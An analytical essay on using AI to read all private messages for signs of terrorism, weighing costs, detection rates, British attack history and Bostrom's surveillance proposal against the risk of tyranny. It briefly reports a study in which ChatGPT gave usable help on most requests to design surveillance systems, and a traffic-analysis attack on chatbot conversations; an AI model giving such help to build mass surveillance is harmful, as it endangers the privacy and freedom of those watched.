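# Using AI to read all private messages for signs of terrorism: security gains and the risk of tyranny

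## The proposal and what has to be weighed

Universal message monitoring is a proposal to find terrorists before they attack by having software read every private message and flag those that suggest someone is planning violence. Police and intelligence agencies already read the messages of people they suspect. Under universal monitoring, software would read everyone's messages, and people would become suspects because of what it flagged. No democracy is publicly known to run such a system, though several have built parts of one.

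The idea is older than the technology. In January 2006 Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, imagined a programme in which computers would scan all electronic communications for suspicious messages and an intelligence officer would look at whatever they picked out. Posner added, in a passage that Young (2006) quotes, that such an officer would be working outside American surveillance law as it stood. A present-day version would have five steps:

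1. The state gets access to the messages, through the companies that carry them or through the phones that send them.
2. A classifier, meaning a program that assigns things to categories, gives each message a score for "possible attack planning".
3. Messages with high scores go to a stronger and more expensive AI model, together with the conversation around them.
4. A human analyst reads whatever the stronger model passes on.
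5. The analyst sends the cases that still look serious to the police, who may investigate, search a home or make an arrest.

Someone has to choose the score at which a message moves to the next stage of review. A lower threshold catches more plotters but also puts more innocent people's conversations in front of an analyst.

### Content, metadata and encryption

A message's content is what the sender communicates, and its metadata is the record of who contacted whom, when, from where and by what service. The security technologist Bruce Schneier explains in Malwarebytes' *In conversation* that the metadata of a phone call is the number, the time, the length of the call and perhaps the location of both phones. Metadata can show that two people are in touch but seldom what they intend, so the proposal depends on reading content to find attack plans.

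Targeted surveillance follows a named person or device because of prior suspicion. Bulk collection gathers the communications or metadata of many people, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Universal message monitoring is bulk collection of the content of the whole population's messages.

End-to-end encryption is an obstacle to this proposal. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message protected this way, so the company carrying it cannot hand over its contents. WhatsApp uses this encryption, and 74% of British online adults used the app on an average day in May 2025, according to the *Communications Market Report 2026* from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. A government that wanted the contents would have to make companies abandon the encryption or require client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a message before encrypting it. Encrypted traffic can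 still reveal some information. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that identifies conversations on a chosen topic from the encrypted traffic between people and chatbots, without decrypting anything. However, knowing the topic would not reveal the details of a plan.

British law comes close to this proposal on paper. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, whether users share it publicly or privately. For terrorism content, the power covers only what users communicate publicly. Macdonald and Hall examine where the line between public and private falls in *Publicising Terrorism in Private*. Hall is the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom published guidance in May 2026 on how it will use these powers. Even if Parliament extended the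 terrorism power to private messages, it would concern material that a service can identify and take down, which is different from two people quietly arranging an attack.

### Why rarity matters

The base rate here is the share of the population that is planning an attack. A false positive is an innocent person or message that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. When the base rate is tiny, even a very accurate classifier can have poor precision, because a small error rate applied to tens of millions of innocent people produces far more false positives than there are plotters to find.

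An operator can restore precision by raising the threshold for flagging a message, but the system will then miss more targets. *Whisper Leak* estimates this trade-off for its own, easier task, assuming that one conversation in 10,000 is a target. For seventeen of the chatbot models tested, the attack could reach a projected precision of 100%, but at that threshold it found only 5 to 20% of the targets. Among 50 million people, one in 10,000 would be 5,000 people, and the number actively preparing an attack is probably much smaller.

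### What language models changed

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (December 2023), Schneier explains why the question arises now by comparing two things a private detective might be hired to do. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports what the person said.

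Surveillance in this sense became cheap once phones, bank cards and websites started recording it as a by-product. Spying stayed expensive because a wiretap produces hours of talk that somebody has to listen to. Earlier police states relied on large numbers of staff and informers to do this. Governments could also search for keywords, but Schneier calls keyword censorship coarse and easy to get around. A language model can summarise an hour of conversation in a page, sort millions of conversations by subject and run in as many copies as its owner will pay for.

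Schneier's *AI and Spying*, a 2025 law-journal version of the argument, includes examples of what an agency might ask such a system to find. One sentence lists everyone who is plotting a crime, people spreading a rumour and people planning to attend a political protest. This matters for mission creep, the use of a power for purposes beyond the one that justified it. An older classifier needed a new word list or new labelled examples before it could look for something else, whereas the operator of a language model only has to rewrite the instruction.

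AI can make surveillance more revealing without any new data collection. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that AI could transcribe, interpret and cross-reference a volume of information that would once have been too hard to sort through. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) goes further and argues that the data American agencies already hold becomes more revealing because they can now parse it.

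Schneier argues convincingly that AI can save the labour of reading messages, but he says much less about accuracy. He grants that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, adding that people do too and that the tools are improving. But summarising a conversation is easier than telling a plotter from a teenager showing off, a novelist or a man quoting a film, so a model that saves labour may still misjudge who is a threat.

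### What one reading costs

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. In a country where 50 million people each send 40 messages a day, the classifier would have to read 2 billion messages a day, or 730 billion a year. At 20 tokens a message, that is 14.6 trillion tokens a year. At an assumed price of $0.05 per million tokens, reading every message once would cost $730,000 a year, or about a cent and a half per person.

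The assumed price matches the current one. OpenAI lists its cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens of input, and at half that for batch jobs, where the customer waits for the results. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists the same price and batch discount, and recommends the model for high-volume classification. Prices have fallen quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by roughly 80% to $0.20 in July 2026, which implies that the same reading would have cost about $15 million at list price before the cut.

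The assumed traffic is, if anything, low. Ofcom's *Personal online communication services* (2023) puts the UK's online messages at over 1,300 billion in 2022, plus 36 billion texts and picture messages. These figures exclude email.

A fairer estimate would also give the classifier some context, since a message like "bring it on Friday" can't be judged on its own. Rereading the previous fifty messages along with each new one multiplies the cost by 51. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models, costs 80 times as much per token as the cheapest class, according to Willison (2026), who tracks model prices. This difference is the reason for the two-stage design. If the first classifier passes on one message in a thousand, each with 1,000 tokens of conversation, the stronger model's share of the cost is about $6 million.

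| What the software reads in a year | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 730 billion messages, cheapest models, batch | $0.05 per million tokens | $0.73 million |
| The same at list price | $0.10 per million tokens | $1.5 million |
| The same, each with the fifty before it, batch | $0.05 per million tokens | $37 million |
| 730 billion messages, strongest models, list price | $8 per million tokens | $117 million |
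| The UK's messages in 2022, batch | $0.05 per million tokens | $1.3 million |
| The UK's phone calls in 2025, transcribed | $0.0045 per minute | $738 million |

The largest machine cost missing from the estimate for text is for phone calls, shown in the last row. Ofcom counted 164 billion minutes of fixed and mobile calls in the UK in 2025, and OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute for transcription. A model that processes audio directly would cost much less. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* counts audio at 25 tokens a second. At the batch price of one of Google's small models, $0.15 per million tokens, processing the same calls would cost roughly $37 million. Google counts an image as 258 tokens, so if a tenth of the 730 billion messages included a picture, the pictures would add under $3 million.

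The cost of human review is harder to reduce. If one message in a million reaches an analyst, that is 730,000 a year, or 2,000 a day. At twenty minutes each, reviewing them would occupy about 150 full-time analysts. At $100,000 per analyst, this would cost some $15 million, twenty times the cost of the first machine reading. If one message in 100,000 reaches an analyst, the cost rises to $150 million. Police time would be extra. Access to the messages has no list price. It would mean rebuilding or breaking the services that people use, which would make those people less secure, and nobody has to enter that harm in a budget.

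Even so, a rich state could afford all of this. Monitoring everyone's messages was once too expensive, but for text it no longer is. Technical knowledge is not much of a barrier either. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that the chatbot gave usable guidance on 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance, treating system design and monitoring code as routine technical work.

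### The comparison

Whether a state should do it depends on more than running costs. Write B for the harm that monitoring prevents in a year, C for its running costs, F for the harm to people it wrongly flags and S for the loss from chilled speech. Write Δp for the amount by which it raises the yearly probability of tyranny, meaning rule that elections, courts, the press or organised opposition can no longer remove or check, and L for the loss that tyranny would bring. Monitoring is worth having only if

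B > C + F + S + Δp × L

with everything in one unit, whether money or years of healthy life.

B counts only attacks that would otherwise have gone ahead, so a plot that an informant or a targeted wiretap would have exposed adds nothing. F ranges from an analyst reading an innocent couple's quarrel to armed police arriving at the wrong door. S stands for the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they think someone is watching. Schneier argues that people under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. In a 2023 Pew survey that Yank-Jacobs cites, 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, but it is much harder to measure how much they would stop saying.

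The final term multiplies a very small probability by a very large harm. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring saves the equivalent of 20 lives a year after subtracting its other harms, and that tyranny would be as bad as losing a million lives. The benefit and the risk then balance if monitoring raises the yearly probability of tyranny (Δp) by 1 in 50,000. Nobody can estimate that probability so precisely. The argument therefore has to rest on mechanisms and precedents: who gained control of earlier systems, what they used them for, and whether anyone could stop them.

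Δp also depends on the country. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems extend the reach of existing authoritarian practices, lower their cost and obscure who is accountable for them, but do not create them. If so, the same software is more dangerous where courts and elections are already weak. A supporter of monitoring can reply that Δp might even be negative, since a mass-casualty attack can push a frightened public towards emergency rule.

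### Three positions

Posner is the bluntest advocate of the view that privacy is worth little against lives. His 2005 op-ed *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* argued that a computer is not a sentient being, so its sifting invades nobody's privacy and keeps most private data from human eyes. At a conference nine years later, reported by The Intercept (2014), Posner said that privacy interests should have "very little weight" where national security is at stake. Techdirt's *Chicago Law Professor Claims No Privacy In Your Emails* (2013) scornfully quoted a law professor who likewise placed the harm at the point where officials use the information to detain, interrogate or harass people. On this view, S is near zero and institutions can be trusted to keep Δp near zero too. Posner thought political abuse "more remote than at any previous period of U.S. history", partly because of partisan rivalry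 and a more competitive press. The first half of the argument is weaker now that a language model can write down a judgment of each person for an official to read later, which a program that matched names and phone numbers did not do. The second half was a claim about America in 2005, and a monitoring system would outlast the conditions that made it seem safe.

Others think safeguards can make monitoring acceptable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) is critical of prediction from personal data, but says AI and data can do good under "restrictive, well-designed controls", which it compares to the controls on nuclear energy. For message monitoring, these might include a court order before an analyst learns a name, a closed list of crimes, prompt deletion of everything that scores low, and outside auditors with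 access to the logs. Such rules would reduce F and S directly. Their effect on Δp is less certain, because the government they are supposed to restrain can usually change them.

The third position is that the capability is too dangerous to build. Anthropic took this position on domestic use in a February 2026 letter to the Pentagon, in which it called mass domestic surveillance by AI "incompatible with democratic values" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Schneier says governments could prohibit mass spying but doubts they will, because they have done nothing to limit mass surveillance. People who oppose building it expect Δp × L to exceed any plausible B, because a later government would inherit a working system and could choose which rules to keep. They have to explain what abstaining achieves when the models are cheap and openly sold, and an aspiring autocrat could assemble the software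 quickly. Their best answer is that the software is useless without the messages, and that in a country whose phones and networks give the state no access, building that access would take years and some public argument.

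## Terrorist attacks in Britain: what reading every message could have prevented

Britain is a good country for estimating B, the harm that universal monitoring would prevent in a year, because official reviews have examined most of its recent terrorist attacks in detail. Britain does not run such a system. MI5, its domestic security service, works from tip-offs, warrants against named people and some bulk collection, so B includes only the additional harm that reading everyone's messages would have prevented.

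### Deaths and disrupted plots

Terrorists killed about 48 people in Great Britain between 2006 and 2025, or 2.4 a year. Five attacks in 2017 killed 36 of them, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *The 2017 Attacks* (2018). Starting the count in 2005 adds the 52 people whom suicide bombers killed in London on 7 July that year, and doubles the average to 4.8. These figures exclude Northern Ireland, which has its own history and counting rules.

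The Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, estimated that a British person's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack in Britain was about 1 in 1.1 million between 1975 and August 2018. At 2.4 deaths a year, the chance is now closer to 1 in 27 million.

Deaths are low partly because the authorities stop many plots. In October 2024 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said they had foiled 43 late-stage plots since 2017, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. A year later he said they had foiled 19 since the start of 2020, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. Together the counts imply that at least 24 plots were foiled from 2017 to 2019, about eight a year, and a little over three a year since then. RUSI's *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK* notes that between July 2021 and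 November 2022 MI5 disrupted eight late-stage plots while three attacks went ahead.

The numbers elsewhere in the West are similar. Europol counted 58 attacks in the European Union in 2024, of which 34 were completed and 19 foiled (Hall, 2026, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*). Left-wing and anarchist groups carried out 21 of them, mainly in Italy. The Global Terrorism Index 2026, as summarised on ReliefWeb, puts deaths across the West in 2025 at 57, up 280% on the year before, which implies about 15 in 2024. A truck attack in New Orleans killed 14 people and a shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia killed 15, together about half of the 2025 total. Because a single attack can account for much of a continent's deaths in a year, an average over a few years is a poor guide to the next one.

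### What the attackers wrote and what MI5 already knew

The best British evidence for monitoring comes from the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in London in May 2013. Five months earlier, one of the two killers, Michael Adebowale, had told an extremist abroad in an online exchange that he wanted to kill a soldier. An American internet company held the exchange, and MI5 learned of it only after the murder. In a 2014 report, the Intelligence and Security Committee judged that the exchange was the one thing that could have been decisive. MI5 had investigated both killers before, but it had not seen the message that would have made Adebowale a priority. A classifier reading every message would very probably have flagged it months before the murder.

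Nothing as clear has come to light for the later attacks. On 22 March 2017 Khalid Masood drove a hired car into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge and stabbed a police officer, killing five people in all. He had bought two carving knives on 9 March, according to the BBC's *Could MI5 have stopped 2017's attacks?*. He had also visited the bridge and watched videos about terrorism. A classifier would have flagged his "Jihad document", but far too late. The Sunday Post's *Manchester bombings could have been prevented had the cards fallen differently* reports that he sent it to numerous WhatsApp contacts minutes before he struck. Masood was a "closed subject of interest", someone MI5 had investigated and then set aside. David Anderson, the lawyer who checked the internal reviews of the 2017 attacks for the government, concluded that neither MI5 nor the police had any reason to expect the attack,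 according to a passage quoted in the Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2017).

Salman Abedi, whose bomb killed 22 people at Manchester Arena two months later, was also a closed subject of interest, but MI5 had more information about him. In early 2017 it received intelligence about him that it judged unrelated to terrorism but that in retrospect was highly relevant. MI5 had also scheduled a meeting to consider whether his case and others might deserve another look, but the bombing happened first. The Sunday Post adds that officials missed a chance to have him stopped at the border after he travelled to Libya in April.

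Whether any of this would have saved the 22 people killed is disputed. MI5 thought it unlikely that a reopened investigation would have stopped Abedi, but John Saunders, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, found in 2023 that there was a realistic possibility that quicker action would have produced intelligence leading to the plot. Police had also taken the phone on which Abedi and a convicted terrorist, Abdalraouf Abdallah, had discussed martyrdom in 2014. The state therefore held revealing messages two and a half years before the bombing but did not draw the right conclusion from them. A monitoring system might have found newer messages between Abedi and his brother Hashem, who helped him gather the chemicals, but somebody would still have had to take the alert seriously.

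The London Bridge attack of June 2017, in which three men killed eight people, is even harder to cite in support of monitoring. MI5 was actively investigating the ringleader, Khuram Butt, at the time and could seek warrants for his communications, but it did not discover the plan. In September, Ahmed Hassan left a bomb on a train at Parsons Green that injured dozens but killed nobody. Hassan was already in Prevent, the government's programme for people at risk of radicalisation. A year before the attack, a lecturer had reported seeing a message on his phone saying that Islamic State had accepted his donation, which is roughly the alert a classifier would have raised.

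On 2 October 2025, Jihad Al-Shamie drove at people outside a Manchester synagogue and stabbed others before police shot him. Two men died, one from a police bullet. Counter-terrorism police said soon afterwards that they had not known of Al-Shamie, though he was on bail over an unrelated allegation of rape. A new alert would therefore have been more useful here than in the 2017 cases, if he had written anything that could trigger one. His best-known message was a call to the emergency services during the attack, in which he claimed it for Islamic State.

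The failure in the Rigby case was clearly in collecting information, and the same may be true of the synagogue attack. In the Manchester Arena and Parsons Green cases, the bigger problem was how officials handled information they already had. In the Westminster case, there was little to collect until the last minutes before the attack.

### Working the estimate

A simple way to turn this record into a number is to start from deaths and keep only those that monitoring could have prevented:

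lives saved per year = deaths per year × share from plots discussed in readable messages × share of those detected × share not found by other means × share stopped in time

With ten deaths a year and shares of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 1.2 lives saved a year. If the starting figure counts deaths that actually happened, existing methods failed to prevent them, so removing the plots "found by other means" would subtract the same successes twice. In that case, the share used for this step is better read as the proportion of cases in which an alert would have given the authorities information they did not already have.

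The share of deaths from attacks that were discussed in readable messages is the least certain estimate. Rigby's is the only death for which the public record shows a plain statement of intent in a private message months ahead, which would make the share 1 of 48, or 2%. If the Abedi brothers and the three London Bridge attackers also wrote something usable, it rises to 31 of 48, or 65%. Investigators do not publish everything they find, so 10% is a fair lower figure. The share is probably falling, because more attackers act alone and have nobody they need to message. Hall reports that attacks by lone actors in the West rose from 32 in 2023 to 52 in 2024. McCallum said in a 2025 speech, reproduced by Hull & Humber Chamber (2025), that MI5's teams mostly focus on individuals and small groups.

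What the AI detects depends on the threshold its operator sets for flagging messages. Young people would be particularly hard to assess. Police arrested 39 people aged 17 or under in terrorism investigations in 2025, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Latest terrorism-related arrest data released*, but far more teenagers than that say violent things without meaning them.

The authorities already have effective ways of finding people who talk, which limits the share that monitoring would add. In one plot that Hall mentions, Islamic State supporters gathered weapons to attack Jews in Britain, and an undercover officer had won the ringleader's trust before police intervened in May 2024. The later section on the American bulk programmes has more direct evidence on this share. The last share, stopping the attack in time, is close to zero for Westminster and high for Rigby.

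| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Discussed in readable messages | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Detected by the classifier | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| New to the authorities | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Stopped in time | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **Lives saved per year** | **0.01** | **0.16** | **1.8** |

The middle column amounts to one life saved every six years. Apart from the number of deaths and the 65%, the inputs are judgments, and readers can substitute their own. Because the formula multiplies the shares, halving any of them halves the answer. A better classifier could not detect plans that nobody typed. The first share matters most because it is the least certain. It varies by a factor of 6.5 between the low and high columns, while the others vary by a factor of three or less.

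These results also lower the risk of tyranny that a supporter can accept. If the loss from tyranny is again set at a million lives, saving 1.8 lives a year would balance a rise of about 1 in 560,000 in the yearly probability of tyranny, and saving 0.16 lives a year would balance a rise of about 1 in 6 million. Both figures ignore all other harms of monitoring.

### Fear, deterrence and the break-even method

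Counting only deaths understates the harm that monitoring could prevent. The attacks of spring and summer 2017 also put almost 200 people in hospital, and the Cato Institute counts 5,267 people wounded by terrorists in the United Kingdom between 1975 and 2018. An attack that kills two people in a place of worship can change how a whole community lives. Attacks also close businesses, frighten people away from trains and synagogues, and lead governments to pass costly laws.

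The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart developed a method that can take in such losses. They put a money value on everything an attack destroys, then work out how many attacks a security measure would have to prevent to pay for itself. This is its break-even point:

attacks to prevent per year = yearly cost of the measure ÷ loss from one attack

In work published in 2011, they applied it to the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on homeland security after 2001. Allowing for the share of risk that the spending might remove, they found it would have to deal with 1,667 attacks a year (more than four a day) that would otherwise have succeeded, each on the scale of the failed 2010 car bomb in Times Square.

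The same calculation can be done for message monitoring, which would cost about $60 million a year to run, based on the earlier figures for machine reading with context and human review. If an attack like Manchester Arena does $500 million of damage, monitoring would have to stop one such attack every eight or nine years to cover that cost. The high estimate above is equivalent to stopping one every twelve years and the middle estimate to one every 140, so neither is enough. But if fear and lost business bring the damage to $5 billion, stopping one every 80 years or so would be enough, and the high estimate easily exceeds that. Whether monitoring is worth the money therefore depends on the losses caused by fear, which nobody has measured well. This calculation also leaves out the harm to innocent people and to free speech.

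Defenders of security spending reply that attacks are rare because of the spending, so the low number of deaths cannot show that it is wasted. This is a fair argument against cutting existing protection, and McCallum's statement that MI5 has intervened in "many hundreds of developing threats" since 2020 gives it some support. It is a weaker argument for a new measure, whose benefit is only what it adds to existing protection. Mueller and Stewart's method also does not rely on the observed number of attacks. It calculates how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to be justified, and leaves officials to argue that so many are coming. A stronger reply is that past averages are a poor guide to very rare and very large attacks, and a weapon able to kill millions would invalidate all of these calculations.

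The formula also leaves out deterrence, which is hard to measure, as Britain's experience shows. Until 2011, section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let police search people in designated areas without suspicion. The House of Commons Library's *Terrorism in Great Britain* reports that officers carried out just under 460,000 such searches from 2007/08 onwards, and that 0.7% led to an arrest. Supporters could say that the searches frightened some people off, but no one could check, because those people would never appear in the figures.

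Plotters who know that software reads every message may stop writing things down, which would reduce the most important share in the formula. But planning in person is slower, and recruiting strangers becomes much riskier. Britain's deadliest attacks since 2005 involved two or more people, so making it harder for plotters to work together might save lives that wouldn't show up in any list of detected messages. However, people planning alone can now get help from a chatbot. McCallum said in October 2026 that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

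### What British law counts as terrorism

An agency deciding what the classifier should look for would probably start from the legal definition of terrorism, which covers more than the plans to kill people considered so far. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, terrorism is the use or threat of certain actions to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, usually with the aim of influencing a government or intimidating the public. The actions include serious violence and endangering life, but also serious damage to property and serious disruption of an electronic system, even if nobody is at risk of injury.

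The Home Secretary can also ban, or "proscribe", an organisation that is "concerned in terrorism". Propaganda can be enough for a ban. Hall describes the 2024 ban on the Islamist group Hizb ut-Tahrir as resting on its praise for attacks, with no claim that it had carried out or prepared any. After a ban, it is a crime to belong to the group, to invite support for it, or to display something that arouses reasonable suspicion that one supports it. Since 2019 it has also been a crime to express an opinion supportive of a banned group while being reckless about whether the listener will be encouraged to support it. This last offence matters most for monitoring because it requires only one listener, so a message to a friend could qualify.

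Until recently such offences produced few cases. Hall counts 17 people charged in 2024 with membership, inviting support or displaying articles as their main offence. In July 2025 the government banned Palestine Action, a group that damages the property of arms companies it links to Israel. The ban came shortly after activists broke into an air base and sprayed paint on two military planes. Terrorism-related arrests rose from 238 in the year to March 2025 to 3,061 in the year to March 2026, and 2,819 of the 3,061 were for supporting Palestine Action (Circuit Magazine, 2026). The people arrested over the group had an average age of 59, compared with 31 for the other people arrested.

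The High Court found the ban on Palestine Action unlawful in February 2026. In June the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), holding that the ban was proportionate. The judges found that the group worked through covert cells, had committed three terrorist incidents involving serious damage to property, and posed a real risk of injury to the public. They also accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people who feared that others might mistake their views for support. The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026) reported that more than 700 prosecutions looked set to proceed after the ruling.

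Huda Ammori, the co-founder who brought the case, took it to the Supreme Court, which heard it in early November 2026 and has yet to rule. Her lawyer told the justices that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions as terrorism, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The government's lawyer said the group was not a "non-violent protest group", according to Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026). Kosmin (2026), a barrister, points out, however, that in the lower courts Ammori had not disputed that the group was "concerned in terrorism". The argument there was about whether a ban went too far.

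Critics want Parliament to narrow the definition of terrorism. The civil-liberties group Liberty would count serious damage to property as terrorism only if it put lives, public safety or national security at serious risk, or involved arson, explosives or firearms. Hall thinks it "unthinkable" to drop property damage from the definition altogether, since a campaign of bombing empty buildings would terrify people and could coerce a government. But he sets out several ways to limit when such damage counts, including an exemption for protest that endangers nobody.

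What a classifier found would depend mostly on how it defined terrorism. In the year to March 2026, police made nearly twelve arrests for supporting Palestine Action for every other terrorism arrest. Software that applied the law could therefore have much higher precision than software that looked for people planning to kill, because supporters are so much more common, but almost none of its correct flags would save a life. It could also miss people who are about to kill. Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, and the authorities did not class the attack as terrorism because they could not establish an ideological cause. To prevent such murders, an agency would have to set the software to look for violence of any kind, which would send many more private conversations to its analysts.

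## Bostrom's high-tech panopticon: surveillance against weapons of mass destruction

The low British estimate assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, in which people with bombs, vans or knives killed dozens at most. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for preparing for far worse attacks. He argues that if one person could easily kill millions, states would need to be able to watch everybody. The system he describes, which nobody has built, would go well beyond monitoring everyone's messages, because it would also record what people do and would have to work in every country.

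### Black balls and easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thinks only luck has kept humanity from drawing one.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his example, a battery, a piece of metal and some glass would have been enough. Scientists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it, and no government could have removed every battery and window pane in time. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

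Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varied motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

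Bostrom's case for surveillance is about weapons of mass destruction becoming too easy to make. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use such a weapon even if it killed them, so the threat of punishment would not deter them. If one person in a million were like this, a country of 50 million would have 50 of them, and the state would have to stop them all before they acted.

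Persuading some of them to change their minds would help surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing users it would take to devastate the world. If the number could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the residual would prevent the devastation in only about 5% of cases.

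The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) makes a similar historical argument. He argues that free societies could tolerate more crime than police states because a single criminal could do only limited damage, and that until now only governments could kill more than a few thousand people.

Surveillance is much less effective against the other dangers Bostrom considers, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. Better control at home could even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states' ability to tax and conscript their people.

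### The freedom tag

To show what intensive surveillance might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may face arrest. They may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways a state could use the system.

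The vignette includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised feed, which goes to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Bostrom also suggests designing the system to run only with the consent of several independent bodies. These measures would make it harder for a rogue officer to spy on a neighbour, but they would do less against a government that could replace the members of those bodies.

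Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For a country of 50 million people, that would be $7 billion a year, more than a hundred times the $60 million estimated earlier for reading their messages. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one additional reason to develop the capacity for a high-tech panopticon, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. The reason supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, which would include destroying a city but not the acts behind most of the Palestine Action arrests. He does not conclude that anyone should build the panopticon, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments.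 He largely leaves the downsides aside on the grounds that they are already well known, though he briefly mentions some, including despots protecting themselves from rebellion and intolerant majorities imposing their views.

Bostrom's most practical argument is that a reliable system would take many years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. States might therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse one begun in a crisis. This is possible, but a panicking government could also take over the idle system.

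### What a million deaths do to the estimate

Suppose that the chance of an attack killing a million people is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that monitoring halves it. The expected benefit is then:

0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500 lives a year

This is about 3,000 times the middle estimate for ordinary terrorism in Britain, and nearly 300 times the high estimate. If tyranny would be as bad as losing a million lives, the harm would cancel the benefit if monitoring raised the yearly probability of tyranny by 1 in 2,000.

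| Yearly chance of the attack | Deaths | Share prevented | Expected lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 50% | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 5% | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 50% | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 5% | 500 |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and we cannot use history to check it. No terrorist has ever killed a million people, but if the yearly chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 92% chance of getting through 80 years without one. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100,000, this would rise to 99.9%. We would expect to have seen no such attack in either case, although the benefit of monitoring would be 100 times greater in the first.

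The investor Albert Wenger made this point in *Surveillance* (2013) with the example of a turkey that trusts the farmer because he has always fed it. Terrorists killed about 3,000 people in the United States from 1999 to 2010, while guns killed 364,000, but one nuclear bomb in Times Square would change the comparison completely. Wenger wanted a debate about which limited, properly supervised programmes people would accept, and did not think the risk justified large secret ones.

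The most important premise is that mass killing could become easy. The claim that some people would want to do it is much less controversial. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), uses the term "recipes for ruin" for cheap and simple instructions that would let people cause a catastrophe. He thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risk come down to whether such recipes exist. He complains that many technology enthusiasts assume, without giving any argument, that they don't.

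### AI and biological weapons

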